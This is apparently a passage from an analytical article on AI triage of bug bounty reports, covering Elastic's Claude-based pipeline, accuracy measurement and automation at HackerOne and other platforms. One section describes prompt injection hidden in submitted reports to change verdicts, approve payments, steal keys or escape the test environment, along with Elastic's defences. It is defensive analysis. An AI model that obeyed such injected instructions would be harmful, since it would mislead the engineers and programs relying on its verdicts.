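4. Check that Elastic still maintains the affected product.
5. Score the severity.
6. Work out whether the system can reproduce the flaw automatically.
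7. Recommend reproducing it, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it, or asking for more.
8. Reread the analysis for bias.

In the third stage, which Elastic considers the most important, Claude has to identify the likely attacker, list the access that person already has, and describe what the flaw would add to it. If only an administrator can reach the flaw, it may add nothing.

A second Claude reviewer then scores the severity before it sees the first analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes straight to an engineer. In testing, the second reviewer caught errors such as inflated severity in roughly 15% of cases.

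About 70% of reports go no further than the analysis. For the others, a separate machine sets up Elastic's software and tries the attack, which confirms about half of them. The rest often fail because the researcher used an old version or because the behaviour is expected under the researcher's settings.

Analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report, and reproduction adds $0.80 to $4.90. If 30% of reports need reproduction, the average cost is between $0.74 and $2.62 per report, which is consistent with the $2 in Elastic's headline. These figures exclude the time of the engineer who still makes the final decision on every report. If reading the AI's summary takes five minutes, the reports from that half-year would need about 116 hours of human work, which would still be a large saving.

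### How accurate is it?

The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. That figure may overstate how well it handles new reports, because Elastic adjusted the rules using its whole history of 3,317 reports, probably including some of the 764. Elastic says performance on new reports is "the number that matters" and has promised to publish it.

The adjustments began with a sample of 300 reports. Over five rounds, agreement on that sample rose from 75% to 84%. The share of the AI's acceptances that were correct rose from 52% to 68%, so almost a third were still wrong. When Elastic tried the rules on the full history, it found weaknesses that the small sample had hidden:

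- The AI accepted too many reports of injection, where an attacker gets software to run text as a command.
- It was too sceptical about cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in someone else's browser, and so rejected real flaws.
- Access control was the hardest category, partly because the AI confused users who exceeded their permissions with administrators who were using theirs.
- Adding new rules made the model pay less attention to the old ones.

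The largest source of error, for both people and AI, was accepting the researcher's description of the problem. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of the system adopted the report's language without checking it.

Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, found the same weakness in severity ratings. They gave eight models 240 real bounty reports and compared the models' CVSS ratings with those agreed between bug hunters and software makers. With prompting alone, no model rated more than half of the reports correctly, and answering "medium" every time would have been right 39% of the time. Every set-up overrated at least 45% of the reports.

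One of those reports showed that an attacker could overwrite files, and mentioned that this might let them plant a login key. Overwriting the files disclosed no data, but the models rated the danger to confidential data as high because they treated planting the key as something the researcher had shown.

Most of the models were old, but the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 also inferred an account takeover that the researcher hadn't claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. It lowered the score to 4.2 when Feng and colleagues gave it a version of the report that separated the observed effects from the researcher's claims. A bounty form could have separate fields for the two. Overrating won't cause a real flaw to be discarded, but if the AI marks most reports as urgent, engineers still have to work out which ones are.

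### Reports written to manipulate the AI

A researcher could hide an instruction in a report telling the AI to rate the flaw critical or approve a payment. Elastic considers this attack, called prompt injection, the most likely one on its system because anyone can send a report. The system also runs code from strangers, which creates further risks.

| What a malicious report might attempt | Elastic's main defences |
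|---|---|
| Change the verdict or approve a payment | A second AI review, and a person who makes the decision |
| Steal passwords or access keys | The HackerOne key stays out of the AI's reach |
| Break out of the test environment | No internet access by default, and a machine that shuts down after 30 minutes |
| Gradually change what the AI accepts | Fixed instructions, with no automatic learning from past verdicts |
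| Use up computing power | Limits on memory and processing, and a five-minute cutoff |

The most important protection is that the AI can't post a message to a researcher or create a task for developers. Its output goes into storage, and separate software copies it into a private comment for the engineers. A successful prompt injection could still produce a persuasive but wrong recommendation, and a tired engineer might approve it.

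Elastic wants the system to learn from its engineers' decisions in future. This should correct some mistakes, but it would weaken the fourth defence in the table, because senders could influence the AI's rules through the reports engineers accept.

*AI-Powered Bug Bounty Triage*, by HackenProof's chief technology officer, Horlan, describes a connector that lets assistants such as Claude read reports from HackenProof's dashboard, change their status, set their severity and post comments. The connector keeps each user's login separate, but Horlan doesn't mention any defence against instructions hidden in a report. Unless a person approves each action, an assistant that follows such instructions could do more damage there than in Elastic's system.

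### Why agreement is a weak measure

Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are valid. A system that rejects all 1,000 would agree with human reviewers 95% of the time, but its missed-flaw rate, the share of valid reports it rejects, would be 100%.

The two kinds of error also have very different consequences. Ellis estimates that a plausible but false report wastes an hour. When a program rejects a real one, the flaw stays in place and the researcher learns that the program isn't worth the effort, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it.

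*From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure how often AI rejects reports of real flaws. The team collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports, 86% of them valid, and asked models to identify the valid ones. GPT-5 was right on 82% of the test reports, fewer than if it had accepted them all. It wrongly rejected 9% of the valid reports and caught only 28% of the invalid ones. When the team also gave it similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections, it caught 86% of the invalid reports in the one category tested.

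Published reports are much more likely to be valid than those in a real queue. The table applies the same error rates to the example of 1,000 reports, of which 50 are valid.

| System | Agreement | Real flaws lost | Missed-flaw rate | Reports left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 95% | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 5% | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 31% | 4 | 9% | 734 |
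| GPT-5 with similar past reports | 86% | 5 | 11% | 181 |

The system at the top has the highest agreement but is useless. GPT-5 with past reports is much more useful. It would remove over 80% of the reading but miss about one real flaw in nine. Newer models may do considerably better.

Elastic's 85% therefore reveals little about the flaws its system would miss. Its figures for the sample of 300 reports don't settle the question either. Both of the cases below would produce exactly the 84% agreement and 68% correct acceptances that Elastic published:

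| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports accepted | 102 | 51 |
| Invalid reports accepted | 48 | 24 |
| Valid reports rejected | 0 | 24 |
| Invalid reports rejected | 150 | 201 |
| Missed-flaw rate | 0% | 32% |

Elastic examined every wrong rejection in the sample, so it knows which of these is closer to the truth. The study would be much more useful to other programs if Elastic published that number.

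Other companies' marketing claims have the same gap. YesWeHack's *Scaling Bug Bounty triage in the AI era* promises customers "zero false positives", which a platform could achieve by passing on only the most obvious flaws. Intigriti claims 95% accuracy for its duplicate detector, but if 5% of reports were duplicates, a detector that never flagged anything would also be 95% accurate.

### Teaching the AI about the product

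Splunk, which makes software for analysing computer logs, argues that a better general model won't solve the problem. In *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, Nitu writes that a model needs to know how the product works, which settings it supports, and which supposed flaws keep turning out to be harmless. Nitu built a system with this knowledge and says it is up to 20 times faster than manual triage, which would cut the time for a typical report from two or three hours to six to nine minutes at best.

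Elastic's experience supports Nitu's view. Many of the flaws reported to Elastic are intended features, such as a function that fetches data from an address the administrator chooses. Telling the AI how often Elastic had accepted each type of report improved its accuracy more than any other change.

A crypto program needs its own rules. HackenProof's published instructions, for instance, cover both attacks on a project's voting system and tokens that deduct a fee from each transfer. A contract that ignores the fee may record more money than it received. Whether that counts as a valid flaw depends on which tokens the contract is meant to support.

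But more information doesn't always help. In the category where Zheng and colleagues added past reports, giving GPT-5 only the list of what each program covers reduced its accuracy from 78% to 70% and raised the share of flaws it missed from 13% to 23%. Giving it past reports with reasons raised its accuracy to 89%.

An AI trained on past decisions can also learn the mistakes in them. If Cosmos Labs trained an AI on its verdicts from spring 2026, the AI would learn to dismiss reports like Park's. Zheng and colleagues also compared 259 pairs of similar reports that had received different verdicts. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. This may be bias, or experienced researchers may have chosen targets where the same weakness did more harm. Either way, an AI that sees who sent a report could learn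 to favour established researchers. Intigriti's tool for predicting validity relies on data such as information about the researcher instead of the report's text.

Nitu's best idea is to require proof for a rejection as well as for an acceptance. Splunk's system can mark a report as a duplicate only if it has the same root cause as an earlier one and affects the same operation. If the evidence conflicts, the verdict stays open. The April report on Cosmos EVM might have stayed open under such a rule, because the code contained the error even though the test attack failed. But engineers then have to look at more of the difficult reports.

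Splunk tracks changed verdicts, reopened cases and wrongly matched duplicates. Nitu says earlier types of mistake had disappeared by the end of two months of testing, but doesn't publish the counts.

### What crypto platforms and HackerOne automate

HackenProof says its AI handles 70% of submissions with no human involved, and it aims for 85% by the end of 2026. At about 6,100 reports a month, 70% is roughly 4,270. If the AI closes all of those and one in a thousand describes a real flaw, it would dismiss about four real flaws a month. At 85%, it would dismiss about five.

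An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent. If 5% of all reports were valid, or 305 a month, losing about four of them would mean missing 1.4% of the real flaws. At GPT-5's miss rate of 9%, the platform would lose about 27 a month.

Most of the lost flaws would be minor. HackenProof advertises more than 1,100 critical flaws among over 85,000 validated reports, or 1.3%. If the lost flaws were typical of those reports, losing four a month would mean losing a critical one about every 18 months. Critical flaws would be lost more often if the 85,000 include reports that HackenProof checked and rejected, since critical flaws would then make up a larger share of the real ones.

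To be fairly sure that its error rate is that low, HackenProof would have to recheck about 3,000 randomly chosen closed reports and find no real flaws among them. That would take about 1,500 hours, or 125 hours a month for a year, which seems reasonable for a platform of this size.

It's unclear what HackenProof means when it says AI "handles" 70% of reports. It offers customers manual, AI and hybrid triage, and recommends hybrid, in which analysts confirm every decision. Either most reports go to programs that chose AI triage, or people later check some of the 70%.

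Immunefi says it flags likely duplicates before the researcher submits a report. This saves both sides some work without rejecting any reports, as long as the researcher can ignore a mistaken warning. Bugbop (2026), another bounty platform, lets researchers submit despite a warning and records when they do, so it can find out how often its warnings are wrong. Firedancer also screens reports with AI, alongside its one-SOL burn, but Jump Crypto hasn't published how often the screening misses real flaws.

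HackerOne automates on a larger scale. Lee says its agents now process nearly half of all reports and close those that are clearly spam, duplicates, informative or inapplicable. HackerOne introduced the automation gradually and says the agents match or beat its human analysts on these simpler decisions. It also says that in October it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

Spam is usually easy to recognize, but it can be hard to judge whether a report is "informative" (HackerOne's counterpart to Cosmos Labs' "informational"), as the dispute with Park showed. An AI that matched human analysts perfectly on those judgments would repeat all their mistakes.

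### Appeals

If a researcher comments on a report that HackerOne's agents have closed, a person reviews it. Programs can also reopen any closed report. Lee says some of the biggest improvements in accuracy came from researchers who disagreed with decisions. Presumably at least some of the closures were wrong, but Lee doesn't say how many.

At Elastic, a person decides before the researcher gets an answer, and Splunk's staff can change the AI's verdict in the internal ticket. HackenProof mediates disputes between researchers and programs, but its description of the service doesn't mention a separate appeal against AI decisions.

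Appeals take little staff time as long as few people use them. Suppose AI agents close 500 of 1,000 reports and senders dispute 20% of the closures. People review 100 of the closed reports, and the automation still saves them from reviewing the other 400. But a chatbot can write an objection as easily as it wrote the report, and if senders dispute every closure, all 500 go back to a person.
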